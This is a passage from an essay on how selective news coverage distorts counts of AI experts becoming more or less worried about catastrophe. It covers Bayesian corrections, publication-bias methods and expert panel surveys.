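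*The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) lists five conditions for such an inference, which Goldberg set out in an earlier book. A source must cover the subject. It must be reliable enough that it would find out and report the fact. Enough time must have passed for it to do so. The person must have heard nothing. The person must also be receptive, meaning that the report would have reached them if it existed.

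The prime minister's resignation easily meets these conditions, but hopeful mind-changes mostly don't, at least for someone who relies on newspapers. Newspapers cover AI, but no newsroom has the job of checking whether safety researchers have become less worried, so it is doubtful that a source exists for this subject. Coverage isn't reliable either, since the large general outlets apparently missed David Dalrymple's lower estimate. Some experts may also have become less worried without telling anyone.

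Time is less of a problem for Dalrymple, who announced his estimate eleven months ago. It is more of a problem for people who become hopeful slowly, since there is no date after which a report is overdue. Receptivity depends on the reader. Someone who follows LessWrong and listens to long podcasts about AI would have come across most of the public changes, so they could learn something from not hearing of any others.

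Pedersen and Kallestrup also discuss the philosopher Axel Gelfert's proposed requirement that news spread beyond whoever first noticed it. A national newspaper, for example, often relies on a news agency, which relies on a reporter. A hopeful post that only specialists read does not meet this requirement, even though anyone could look it up.

Not hearing about a mind-change is much stronger evidence that none happened when the expert is famous. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that Hinton became much less worried over the past year, and is 95% sure of having heard if he had. Hearing nothing is 20 times more probable if he didn't change his mind than if he did, so the chance that he did falls to about 0.6%. For a little-known researcher whose change had only a 5% chance of reaching the reader, hearing nothing lowers the chance from 10% to 9.5%. Readers can therefore be fairly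 confident that Hinton hasn't recanted, but they have little basis for an opinion about researchers they have never heard of.

*Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure* (Catherine Hundleby, 2020) connects Goldberg's inference with the dismissal of surprising claims. A person who is sure they would have heard sees no need to ask, so the inference cuts the discussion short. That is sensible when coverage is good, but when it is poor, a newspaper reader may dismiss the one person who could have told them that several researchers had become more hopeful.

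A source that wants to persuade can also be informative when it runs out of things to say. Yudkowsky's essay begins with a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer may not lie but can leave things out. Yudkowsky wrote in a comment that a listener's confidence should start at 50% and rise with each point in the box's favour, because more could follow. It should drop sharply when the arguer stops, because the listener then knows there are no more. Another commenter pointed out that this applies only if the arguer chose to stop. If lightning interrupts the arguer after the first sentence, the listener has learned almost nothing.

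A list of three experts who became worried about AI risk is some evidence that few others have said so publicly if a campaigner searched hard and found only three, but not if an editor stopped at three because the page was full.

### When the report itself carries information

So far the filter has mostly made reports less informative. Nimark's (2014) *Man-Bites-Dog Business Cycles* shows that it can also add information. The title refers to an old rule of journalism, that a dog biting a man isn't news but a man biting a dog is. Nimark calls a piece of news a "man-bites-dog signal" if people are more likely to receive it when something unusual has happened. His example is Movers, a Bloomberg Television segment that covers the few stocks whose prices changed most that day. A viewer who learns only that a company will feature in Movers can tell that its price probably moved a lot.

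In the 2013 working paper, Nimark proves this with Bayes' rule. Write U for an unusual event, O for an ordinary one, and R for the appearance of a report. Then:

P(U | R) / P(O | R) = [P(R | U) / P(R | O)] × [P(U) / P(O)]

The last factor is the odds before any news. The factor before it is the likelihood ratio for the existence of a report, which is greater than 1 because journalists are more likely to cover the unusual event. If no report appears, the odds move toward the ordinary event.

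Suppose that 2% of experts dramatically change their estimate of the danger in a given year, and that journalists write about 40% of those experts but only 1% of the rest. If a reader learns that there is a story about a particular expert's views, the chance that the expert has dramatically changed their estimate rises from 2% to 45%, even before the reader opens the story. If there is no story, the chance falls to 1.2%. Nimark's rule favours unusual changes in either direction, so the existence of the story doesn't show whether the expert became more worried or more hopeful.

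Nimark also shows that a vague report can leave a sensible person less certain than no report at all. For example, because large moves attract coverage, a reader's uncertainty about how far an expert has moved might have a variance of 1 when no report appears and 4 when one does. Reading a report whose error has a variance of 2 would reduce the 4 to 1 / (1/4 + 1/2), or about 1.33, which is still a third more than with no report. An error variance of 0.5 would reduce it to 0.44, leaving the reader more certain than with no report.

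Dalrymple's warning in the Guardian was close to the vague kind. A careful reader could have inferred that something about his views was newsworthy, but not whether his estimate had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

Nimark was mainly interested in the economy, and his data gave the idea only qualified support. In the working paper, the model that best fitted American data had a public signal in every period, and volatility varied for other reasons. This is a reason to doubt that selective news explains much about recessions, but it doesn't affect the result about individual reports, which follows from the definition.

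### How well people correct for selection

All of this assumes that readers think about the reports they didn't get. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested whether people do this when they know exactly how a source chooses what to show them. Treating a selected sample as if it were the whole is called selection neglect.

Participants in a laboratory in Bonn estimated the average of six numbers that a computer had drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They could earn up to €18 for accuracy. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed every remaining number on the same side of 100 as the guess, and added numbers from the other side only if needed to show at least three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

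In one round the numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 90 and 50. A participant who had guessed "above" saw the four high numbers, which average 130. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70, and including them brings the estimate down to 110. A control group of 38 people saw a 70 in place of each missing number, and their average answer was 109.8. The 74 people who had to work out the missing numbers gave an average answer of 119.4, about halfway between the correct estimate and the average of the numbers they saw.

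Across all eight rounds, Enke scored each answer from 0 (correcting fully) to 1 (averaging only the visible numbers). Selected information raised the score by 0.4 to 0.6. But few people consistently made a partial correction. About half of the participants answered consistently enough to have an identifiable method, and 87% of those either corrected fully or ignored the missing numbers. Six practice rounds with feedback made no difference.

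When Enke asked what ten numbers would average if they were all above 100, or all below it, almost 80% of people answered correctly. Most could do the arithmetic, but the missing numbers hadn't come to mind. When he added a hint to pay attention to the numbers the computer didn't show, neglect of the missing numbers fell by about half. People also neglected them more when the visible numbers were harder to average, even though working out the missing ones was just as easy. In an earlier version of the experiment, participants saw the estimates of two other people with the same information, and most stuck to their own.

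News readers face a harder problem than Enke's participants, since nobody tells them the selection rule or how many cases are missing. But his computer selected numbers that agreed with each participant's first guess, which is more like a social media feed than a newspaper looking for a surprising story. The error might therefore be larger or smaller for news about experts.

Related work suggests that selection neglect also occurs outside guessing averages. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong evidence of it in an investment game where people learned from the results of others. The bias was worse when the other players were more sophisticated. Skilled investors avoid bad projects, so the visible results look better than those of the full range of projects. Something similar could happen if outsiders judge how often experts change their minds by the well-argued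 changes that careful writers choose to publish.

### "It's only selection, so ignore it"

Yudkowsky warns against using selection effects to dismiss every report of a worried expert, because people can use the same argument against any evidence they dislike. Every opinion a person hears has reached them through some filter, so someone could dismiss Hinton on the grounds that newspapers favor warnings, then dismiss Dalrymple on the grounds that AI podcasts favor optimists.

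When selection makes a report almost uninformative, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so it should barely change the reader's estimate. A reader who raised their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 20% after a run of alarming headlines might reasonably return to 10% after learning how journalists chose those headlines. Going down to 2% would require evidence that the danger is small, which journalists' selection habits don't provide.

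The value of a reported mind-change also depends on whether the selection happened before or after the expert formed the view. Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* describes a clever arguer who is paid to argue that a particular box contains a diamond. The arguer starts with the conclusion and then looks for support, so the conclusion shows only which box's owner paid more. A curious inquirer examines the boxes before writing down a probability, so the answer depends on what the boxes are like. An expert can be a curious inquirer even if the journalist who picked that expert was behaving like a clever arguer. Selection by the press distorts how many such experts a reader hears about, but not how carefully each one reached a conclusion.

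Readers can also judge many of the experts' reasons for themselves, and the better they can do so, the less it matters how those reasons reached them. Other mathematicians can check Alex Turner's claim that his theorems imply little about trained networks, whoever publicized it. Jan Leike's case for optimism rests partly on audit scores, which critics have examined and disputed.

This defence doesn't help much with Dalrymple's main reason for hope, which is his own experience with the models. Outsiders can't check that experience, so they have to ask how many other people spent as long with the same models and came away unimpressed, which is the pool-size problem again. The same applies to an insider who says the danger is far greater than the public realises but can't reveal why.

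Readers who can assess every argument they hear will still reach the wrong conclusion if they hear an unrepresentative selection. If there were ten sound arguments of equal strength about AI risk, five for danger and five for safety, and each doubled or halved the odds of danger, they would cancel out, and someone who began at 50% should end there. A reader who also began at 50% but heard all five arguments for danger and only two for safety would arrive at odds of 8 to 1, or 89%, without misjudging any of them. Nuño Sempere made this kind of complaint about the case for AI risk, and Rob Bensinger replied that the missing arguments are easy enough to find.

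Yudkowsky says people should be much more careful when they hear an argument for the first time, from one side only, than when they already know the debate well. Someone who knows the debate and is annoyed by an argument for the other side has probably heard the best arguments for their own side, and has no reason to assume that any are missing. Most people who learned about AI risk from Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 were in the first position.

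The obvious remedy is to look for the best opponent. Yudkowsky says that nobody can really trust the theory of natural selection until they have listened to creationists for five minutes, because the weakness of the opposing case is reassuring. A commenter under his essay objected that a theory should stand on its predictions, and that bad opponents don't prove it right. Bad arguments are especially poor evidence when a television producer chose the opponent for being available at short notice.

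Readers who want a fair test could compare Leike's hopeful essay with Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. They know the same evidence and disagree about what it implies for more powerful systems, so each raises objections the other might leave out. But both work at Anthropic, so neither is likely to raise objections that occur only to people who would never work there.

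## How can the count be corrected, with numbers?

An observer who knew how often each kind of mind-change becomes public could correct the count by dividing each kind's count by its rate. Nobody knows those rates for AI experts, so the observer also needs a way to judge how much evidence a count provides when the rates are uncertain.

In an invented example, a field has 1,000 experts. Over one year, 30 grow more worried about catastrophe from AI and 50 grow more hopeful, so the net shift is toward hope. Journalists report 20% of the moves toward concern and 2% of the moves toward hope. Someone who follows the news hears of six experts who became more worried and one who became more hopeful, and concludes that the field is turning pessimistic.

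### Weighting each report

To correct the count, the observer divides the number of reported moves in each direction by its publicity rate. Six reported moves toward concern divided by 0.2 gives 30 actual moves, and one reported move toward hope divided by 0.02 gives 50. Each report toward concern therefore counts as five moves, and each report toward hope as 50. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. Pollsters use it to calculate a national average after deliberately oversampling a small region.

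The answer is exactly right here because the example uses the expected number of reported cases. Real counts vary by chance, and the count for the direction with little coverage varies most relative to its size. If 50 experts become hopeful and each has a 2% chance of making the news, there is a 36% chance that none of them does, which would make the corrected number zero, and a 26% chance that two or more do, which would make it at least 100. Weighting removes the bias, but the corrected figure for any one year can still be far from the truth.

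An observer may have a rough idea of the ratio between the two publicity rates without knowing either rate. In the example this ratio, r, is 20% divided by 2%, or 10. Knowing r is enough to recover the proportion of mind-changes in each direction, but not the totals. Dividing the six worried experts by 10 gives 0.6 for each hopeful one, the same proportion as 30 to 50.

In January 2024, Paul Christiano estimated how much uneven response rates could have inflated a survey result, in a comment under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). The post summarised an AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, in which a third to a half of participants gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. Another commenter pointed out that only 15% of invitees had replied, and suspected that many unconcerned researchers hadn't opened the survey. Christiano took the share of worried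 participants as 40% and supposed that worried researchers had been three times as likely to answer. Dividing 40 by three leaves about 13 worried researchers for every 60 others, so the true share would be 18%, which he put at 20%.

He thought a factor of three was implausibly large. The invitation described the survey as being about progress in AI, which gave worried people no special reason to reply, and response rates differed between groups, such as academics and industry researchers, by a factor of at most about 1.5. At that ratio, the true figure might be about 31% rather than 40% if concerned researchers replied more often, or 50% if unconcerned researchers did. News coverage could easily have a higher ratio than the survey, because editors choose stories for their content, while AI Impacts invited researchers without knowing their views.

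### What six against one is worth

The corrected balance is a best guess, and the observer also needs to know how strongly the count supports it. One way is to compare two hypotheses about the field. Under the concern hypothesis, 5% of experts grow more worried during the year and 3% grow more hopeful. Under the hope hypothesis, 3% grow more worried and 5% grow more hopeful. The invented field fits the hope hypothesis, but the observer doesn't know that.

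The likelihood ratio depends on r. Suppose first that the concern hypothesis is true. For every five moves toward concern there are three toward hope, and journalists report the worried ones r times as readily, so reports appear in the proportion 5r to 3. The chance that any given report is about a worried expert is therefore 5r/(5r + 3). Under the hope hypothesis it is 3r/(3r + 5). Dividing the first chance by the second shows how far one report of a worried expert favours the concern hypothesis:

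(5/3) × (3r + 5)/(5r + 3)

The same steps for a report of a hopeful expert give:

(3/5) × (3r + 5)/(5r + 3)

The observer has heard seven reports, six of the first kind and one of the second. Multiplying all seven factors together gives the likelihood ratio for the whole count:

(5/3)⁵ × ((3r + 5)/(5r + 3))⁷

The table applies this formula to five values of r. The last column assumes that the observer initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely.

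| Publicity ratio r | Corrected balance, worried to hopeful | Likelihood ratio for the concern hypothesis | Confidence in the concern hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 to 1 | 13 | 93% |
| 2 | 3 to 1 | 4 | 80% |
| 6 | 1 to 1 | 1 | 51% |
| 10 | 3 to 5 | 0.7 | 41% |
| 18 | 1 to 3 | 0.5 | 35% |

If journalists report moves in both directions equally readily, six reports of worried experts against one of a hopeful expert are fairly strong evidence that the field is becoming more worried. If they report moves toward concern ten times as readily, the same seven reports slightly favour the opposite conclusion. Each report of a worried expert then raises the odds that the field is becoming more worried by only about 10%, because such reports would be common either way. The one report of a hopeful expert multiplies those odds by 0.4, and it would take about ten reports of worried experts to cancel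 it out.

This gives a simple break-even rule. The observer divides the number of reported moves toward concern by the number toward hope, and the reports show a net move toward concern only if r is likely to be smaller than the result. With six reports against one, r would have to be below about six, and the formula puts the exact break-even point at 6.2. The choice of hypotheses greatly affects the strength of the evidence but hardly changes the break-even point. If the hypotheses were further apart, with 6% of experts moving one way and 2% the other, the likelihood ratio at r = 1 would rise from 13 to 243, but the break-even point would rise only to 6.9.

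Even an extreme filter cannot turn six worried reports and one hopeful one into strong evidence for hope. As r grows, the worried reports lose their value as evidence, and the likelihood ratio approaches 0.36, the value of the hopeful report alone. In that limit, an observer who began at 50% would end at 26%.

With so few hopeful reports, a single one can change the conclusion. If the observer had heard about the six worried experts but missed the one hopeful expert, the likelihood ratio at r = 10 would be 1.8 instead of 0.7, and the count would favour concern.

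### When the ratio is uncertain

Few observers could defend a single value of r. An observer who thinks 2, 6 and 18 are equally likely should work out how probable the count is under each hypothesis, average those probabilities over the three values of r, and then divide one average by the other. It would be a mistake to average the three likelihood ratios from the table, 4, 1 and 0.5, which gives about 1.9. The table gives the chance that seven reports would split six to one.

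| Publicity ratio r | If the concern hypothesis is true | If the hope hypothesis is true |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 8% |
| 6 | 36% | 35% |
| 18 | 19% | 35% |
| Average | 29% | 26% |

The averages are 29% and 26%, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.1, which is almost no evidence. An observer who started at 50% should move to 53%.

Averaging the ratios is a mistake because the count is also evidence about r. If the field is moving toward hope, a six-to-one count would be surprising at r = 2 but ordinary at r = 18. So the filter is probably strong if the hope hypothesis is true, but it could be weak if the concern hypothesis is true.

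Hearing more news of the same kind doesn't help. With 60 reports of worried experts and ten of hopeful ones, and the same three possible values of r, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.0. A larger sample makes the observed proportion more precise, but the uncertainty here is about how that proportion relates to the field. Learning about the filter is much more useful. If the observer could rule out an r of 18, leaving 2 and 6 as equally likely, the original seven reports would have a likelihood ratio of 1.6.

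### Using the size of the pool

So far the observer has used only the balance between the two kinds of report. The total number of reports also matters if the observer knows the number of experts in the pool and both publicity rates, not just their ratio.

Under the concern hypothesis, 50 of the 1,000 experts in the invented field grow worried and 30 grow hopeful. At publicity rates of 20% and 2%, an observer should expect to hear of 10 worried experts and 0.6 hopeful ones, or 10.6 in all. Under the hope hypothesis, 30 grow worried and 50 grow hopeful, so the observer should expect to hear of six and one, which is exactly what the news contained. A total of seven reports is about half as probable under the concern hypothesis as under the hope hypothesis. Multiplying this factor of 0.5 by the 0.7 from the balance gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.35. The evidence for hope is now about as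 strong as the balance alone could provide under the most extreme filter.

The evidence from the total depends on the actual reporting rates, not just their ratio. If journalists reported 10% of moves toward concern and 1% of moves toward hope, r would still be 10. But the concern hypothesis would then predict 5.3 reports and the hope hypothesis 3.5, so hearing seven would favour concern. The combined likelihood ratio would be 2.1 in favour of concern, reversing the earlier result. An observer who knows r only roughly should therefore leave the total out of the calculation, since a wrong guess about the rates can reverse the answer.

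### Mind-changes that share a cause

These calculations treat the seven reports as independent, but mind-changes that share a cause are weaker evidence about the field than unconnected ones.

Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem. When they interview several members of each household, the answers tend to be alike, so each extra interview adds less information. If there are n answers and the correlation between any two is ρ, they are worth about

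n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers. Six mind-changes with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 6/3.5, or about 1.7. With a correlation of 0.1 they would be worth four. At a correlation of 0.5 the total can never exceed two, however many experts change their minds.

At r = 1, each report of a worried expert multiplies the odds of the concern hypothesis by 5/3, and the hopeful report multiplies them by 3/5. The discount, which counts the six worried reports as only 1.7, lowers the likelihood ratio from 13 to about 1.4. This method is rough because the formula describes the precision of an average and wasn't designed for likelihood ratios. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI experts either, so it is better to try several values.

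The discount applies to what the reports show about other experts, not to the number of people who changed their minds or the quality of their reasons. If ten experts examine the same model and all find it alarming, they have at least checked one another's judgement of that model.

The same discount should apply to experts who became more hopeful. ChatGPT may have prompted both Hinton and Bengio to change their minds, but the hopeful researchers also share a cause, since almost all of them point to the behaviour of language models. Counting the worried experts as one event and the hopeful ones as several would bias the comparison as badly as press coverage might.

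### How researchers measure a filter

Scientific publishing has a similar problem. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find a clear effect, and researchers often don't submit the others. Andrews and Kasy (2019), in *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias*, worked out how to estimate the strength of this selection from the published studies themselves. Their model combines the choices of researchers and journals, much as r combines an expert's reluctance to speak with an editor's lack of interest.

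Their first method uses replications, in which a second team repeats a published experiment with new participants. A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce an effect that large. If the original study and its replication are the same size and both are published whatever they find, cases in which only the original is significant should be as common as cases in which only the replication is. If journals instead print every significant original result but only one in ten of the others, and the replications are still always published, the first kind of case will be ten times as common as the second among published studies. The ratio between the two therefore measures how strongly journals favor significant results.

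The second method compares small studies with large ones and needs no replications. If study size is unrelated to the true effect, the results of small studies should look like those of large ones, only more scattered. If unimpressive results are missing from the published small studies, the gap shows how strongly journals selected against them.

Using replications of 18 economics experiments, Andrews and Kasy estimated that significant results were more than 30 times as likely to be published as others. A second method gave about 26. After they corrected the 18 results for this bias, the margin of error included zero for 12 of them, up from two. In psychology, using 73 studies, they estimated that clearly significant results were over 100 times as likely to be published as clearly insignificant ones.

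Both methods estimate publication probabilities only "up to scale". They can show that one kind of result is 30 times as likely to be published as another, but not whether the rates are 60% and 2% or 30% and 1%. The ratio is enough to correct the published results, just as r alone is enough to correct the balance of mind-changes.

Neither method carries over easily to AI experts. A study has an estimate and a margin of error, and another team can repeat it. An expert's mind-change has a direction and sometimes a rough number, but nobody can rerun it to see whether it would have gone the other way. Researchers would have to use a more direct method, which Andrews and Kasy mention for cases where the unpublished results are also available. Here, that would be the study of matched mind-changes outlined earlier, which needs a large list of coded cases that nobody has made.

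Having too few cases is also a serious obstacle. Andrews and Kasy also analysed 1,000 estimates, from 37 studies, of how minimum wages affect employment. They found that studies reporting a statistically significant loss of jobs were about three times as likely to be published as studies with no significant result. But they couldn't tell whether studies reporting a significant gain in jobs were less likely to be published than those reporting a loss. Their main estimate was that gains were about 70% as likely to be published, but other reasonable versions of the analysis gave figures from 23% to 117%. An observer of AI experts similarly wants to know whether the direction of a mind-change affects its publicity, and 1,000 estimates weren't enough to settle the question of direction for minimum wages.

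### Trying a range of ratios

Mathur and VanderWeele (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis for publication bias in meta‐analyses*, offer a better model for small samples. They argue that estimates of the filter's strength are often unstable when there are few studies, so they instead ask how strong the filter would have to be to explain a result away. The conclusion is fairly safe if significant positive studies would need to be 30 times as likely to appear as the rest, but not if they would need to be only twice as likely.

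In the simplest version of their method, they total the evidence separately for the studies that journals favour and for the others. If the favoured total is five times as large as the other and points the opposite way, correcting for a filter of strength five brings the overall effect to zero. The break-even rule is the same calculation, with six reports of worried experts and one report of a hopeful expert in place of the two totals.

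Studies that journals don't favour may still show a small effect in the same direction as the others. Mathur and VanderWeele reanalysed 75 studies of violent video games and aggression and found that no filter of the kind they modelled could remove the link, because the studies without significant positive results still showed a weak link when taken alone. Reports of hopeful experts, by contrast, always point away from concern. If the observer has heard of at least one, then however many worried experts there are, some value of r will be high enough to cancel them, and the observer has to judge whether that value is plausible.

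Mathur and VanderWeele estimated the strength of the filter in 58 collections of studies from several fields. They included only collections with at least 40 studies and at least three on each side of the filter, because estimates from smaller ones are unreliable. A set of six worried experts and one hopeful one would fail both requirements.

The average ratio was 1.17, much lower than expected, and 95% of the true ratios were probably below about 3.5. For one group of collections, on the psychology of child development, the average was 4.7. These figures show how much the strength of a filter can vary, even between collections of academic research, but they are not estimates of r for AI news, because newspapers and scientific journals choose material in very different ways. The overall average may be low partly because it includes results that researchers reported but didn't emphasise, which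 suggests that looking beyond the headlines weakens the filter.

### Estimating the cases nobody reported

Another approach is to compare two incomplete lists. HRDAG (2015), a group that applies statistics to human rights abuses, describes using it to estimate how many killings are missing from every record. If two organisations compile lists of victims and many names appear on both, the lists probably contain most of the victims, while a small overlap suggests that many more are missing from both. Statisticians call this capture-recapture, after marking animals, releasing them and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The Strauss Center's *No News Is Good News* describes a proposal by Cullen Hendrix and Idean Salehyan to use the same method where events go unreported.

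In the invented field, newspapers report six moves toward concern. Suppose that a specialist newsletter independently reports ten, and that two experts appear in both. The newsletter found two of the newspapers' six cases, so it probably found about a third of all cases. Its ten cases would then imply a total of about 30. This matches the true number without assuming a publicity rate for the newspapers.

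The method fails for moves toward hope because newspapers report only one of them. Even if the newsletter found 20 of the 50, it would have a 60% chance of missing that one, and with no overlap the calculation gives no estimate.

The method also assumes that appearing on one list doesn't affect the chance of appearing on the other. A newsletter whose writers read newspapers violates that assumption. If they pick up cases that newspapers have already reported, the overlap will be too large and the estimate of missing cases too small. If they deliberately look for experts whom newspapers ignored, the estimate will be too large.

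### How corrections go wrong

People often correct only one of the two numbers. An observer who learns that journalists report a fifth of moves toward concern might turn the six reported moves into 30 but leave the single hopeful expert as one, which gives a ratio of 30 to one. Someone who suspects that hopeful experts go unnoticed might turn the one into 50 but leave the six worried experts alone, and conclude that hopeful changes outnumber worried ones by more than eight to one. The true figures are 30 worried and 50 hopeful, so the first observer gets the direction wrong, and the second gets it right but overstates the difference.

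An observer can also choose r to get a preferred answer. Six worried experts against one hopeful one becomes three to one in favour of concern if r is 2, and three to one in favour of hope if r is 18. Either value might sound reasonable to someone who already holds the matching view. A useful test is to reverse the count and see whether the same r is acceptable. If the news had contained one worried expert and six hopeful ones, someone who believed that r was 10 would have to treat this as evidence of about 235 to 1 for the hope hypothesis, and if they wouldn't accept that, they don't really believe that r is 10.

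The third error is to estimate r once and keep using it after news coverage has changed. In *Political Processes and Local Newspaper Coverage of Protest Events*, Oliver and Maney (2000) compared police records of protests in Madison, Wisconsin, from 1993 to 1996 with reports in the city's two daily newspapers. The share of protests that got any coverage was 42%, 47%, 62% and 35% in successive years. In 1995 the newspapers mentioned about 42 of the 68 protests on record, and in 1996 about 27 of 77. Protest therefore seemed to decline when it had increased. A researcher who corrected the 1996 figure with the previous year's rate would have estimated 44 protests instead of 77.

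Oliver and Maney suggest that the 1996 presidential election took up newspaper space. A newspaper has a roughly fixed amount of room for news, which journalists call the news hole, so an event's chance of coverage depends partly on what else is happening. If a busy news year halves the coverage of worried and hopeful experts alike, the totals will be wrong but r will stay the same. In Madison, though, coverage changed differently for different kinds of protest. The newspapers tracked protests about bills before the state legislature fairly well, but their reports of other protests fell in 1996 while the number of those protests rose sharply. A similar difference between worried and hopeful experts would change r.

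Public interest in a subject has a similar effect. In *Images of protest*, McCarthy, McPhail and Smith (1996) compared police records of demonstrations in Washington with coverage in two national newspapers and on three television networks, and found that the media were more likely to cover protests about issues they were already paying attention to. If the same applies to AI, worried experts could probably get into the news more easily than usual in the weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026.

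Suppose that in the invented field's second year, as many experts change their minds in each direction as before, but a famous warning leads journalists to report 40% of moves toward concern instead of 20%. They still report 2% of moves toward hope. The news now includes 12 moves toward concern and one toward hope, so worry appears to have doubled. An observer who still uses r = 10 will calculate a balance of 1.2 to 1 and conclude that the field has turned toward concern. The correct r is now 20, which gives 0.6 to 1, the same as the year before.

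### A procedure for observers

1. Fix the pool and the period. Then write down a low, a middle and a high value for r, with a reason for each, before counting anything.
2. Count the moves in both directions from the same sources over the same period, leaving out restated views and changes about timing.
3. Group the mind-changes that seem to share a cause, and apply the discount to both directions with more than one value for the correlation.
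4. Divide the number of moves toward concern by the number of moves toward hope. If all three values of r are below the result, the count supports a net move toward concern. If all three are above it, the count supports a net move toward hope. If they fall on both sides, the count is worth very little, and the observer should keep roughly the opinion they had before.
5. Repeat the calculation with one more report, and then one fewer, in the direction with less coverage. If the answer changes, treat it as undecided.
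6. Choose the three values of r again before comparing one year with another, especially if a famous warning or a crowded news year came in between.

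## Where can mind-changes be found that no editor chose?

The best place to look is a panel, a fixed group of people who answer the same questions at intervals. Organisers choose the members before anyone knows who will change their mind, so a quiet change counts as much as a dramatic one. But by its ninth round, in June 2026, the main panel of AI experts had not reported any changes in its members' estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Surveys, audience polls and forum threads supply some of the missing evidence, but each has its own selection effects.

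### The same experts, nine months apart

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events. The panel defines "expert" broadly. Of the 277 experts who answered the second round, 97 worked at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry, according to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), so fewer than half were AI researchers.

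In summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, panel members gave the probability that AI would reach each level of the forecaster Nate Silver's scale of technological importance by 2040. On this scale, credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both rounds.

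The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Although these averages changed little, about a quarter of participants moved by more than one level, 15% up and 11% down. Both "experts now expect more from AI" and "one expert in nine now expects much less" would have been accurate headlines, but news coverage of only those who moved up would have left out a group nearly as large that moved down.

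These changes of mind are about how important AI will be, not how dangerous. A person can expect AI to matter as much as agriculture and also expect it to be safe. In the same round, 57.5% of experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

The next round did ask about danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance that AI causes such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI improves slowly, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. For 2050, the figures were 1% and 5%.

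Asking about slow and rapid progress separately is useful for tracking mind-changes. Suppose an expert accepts both of those figures for 2100 and thinks the two scenarios equally likely. Her overall estimate is 6%. If she then becomes 90% sure that progress will be rapid, it rises to 9.2%, although she hasn't changed her mind about how dangerous either scenario is. An ordinary p(doom) figure would make her look about 50% more worried. Her answers to LEAP's two questions would stay the same, showing that only her timeline had changed.

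If the institute repeats these questions in 2027, observers will also be able to estimate the publicity ratio, r. Suppose 15% of the panel became more worried and 11% less worried, while newspapers reported on six experts who had become more worried and one who had become less worried. The true balance would be about 1.4 to 1 and the reported balance 6 to 1, so r, the second divided by the first, would be about 4.4. No other existing source could measure the true balance so directly.

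LEAP still has selection effects. People who agree to answer questions for three years are probably more interested in AI's future than their colleagues are, and some drop out or skip rounds. The comparison includes 264 people, roughly two-thirds of the 339 experts and about 60 superforecasters the institute recruited.

The wording of the questions can also cause problems. LEAP settles some of them by what the panel will later agree on, so members are predicting one another's opinions. The institute revised its report after readers found an error in how it had presented one such question. A similar question in the 2026 round asks for the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert said 80%. A member could raise their estimate simply because colleagues seemed more impressed by AI than before.

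Survey answers also go out of date quickly. In the same round, experts predicted the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a skilled person, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened and passed three hours before the survey closed.

Forecasters can reduce selection by committing to publish updates even when their views have barely changed. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had become only slightly shorter and that it planned to keep updating them regularly. Such reports rarely make the news, but without them outsiders can't tell whether a forecaster's view has stayed the same or the forecaster just hasn't published a new one. These forecasts are about when AI will arrive, and few experts, if any, publish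 their p(doom) on a similar schedule.

### Changes measured around an argument

Another approach is to ask people for an estimate, present an argument and ask again. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports anonymous polls of the audience before and after the event. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing.

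Respondents to the poll estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 stayed in the same range. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The people who knew least about the subject changed their views most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it became more worried, and none became less worried. Of the ten who described their familiarity as "expert level", none became more worried and two became less worried. Kestin and Soares suggest that these ten may have been better able to appreciate the point about human writing. That is possible, but two people are very little evidence, and "expert level" described how much they had heard about the arguments, not whether they worked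 in AI.

This count includes people whom a journalist would have ignored, such as the 54 whose views didn't change. But the audience chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and Soares, who gave the talk, is also an author of the study. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with the talk they had just heard, though anonymity should have reduced it. About 180 people attended, so about half aren't in the results. Rises and falls in worry would balance across the whole room only if the missing 91 people had 23 more falls than rises. That would be surprising, so the talk probably made its audience more worried.

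The direction of the audience's shift is much less informative than its size, because the main speaker was arguing that AI is dangerous. An hour with an optimistic researcher might have moved the same audience the other way.

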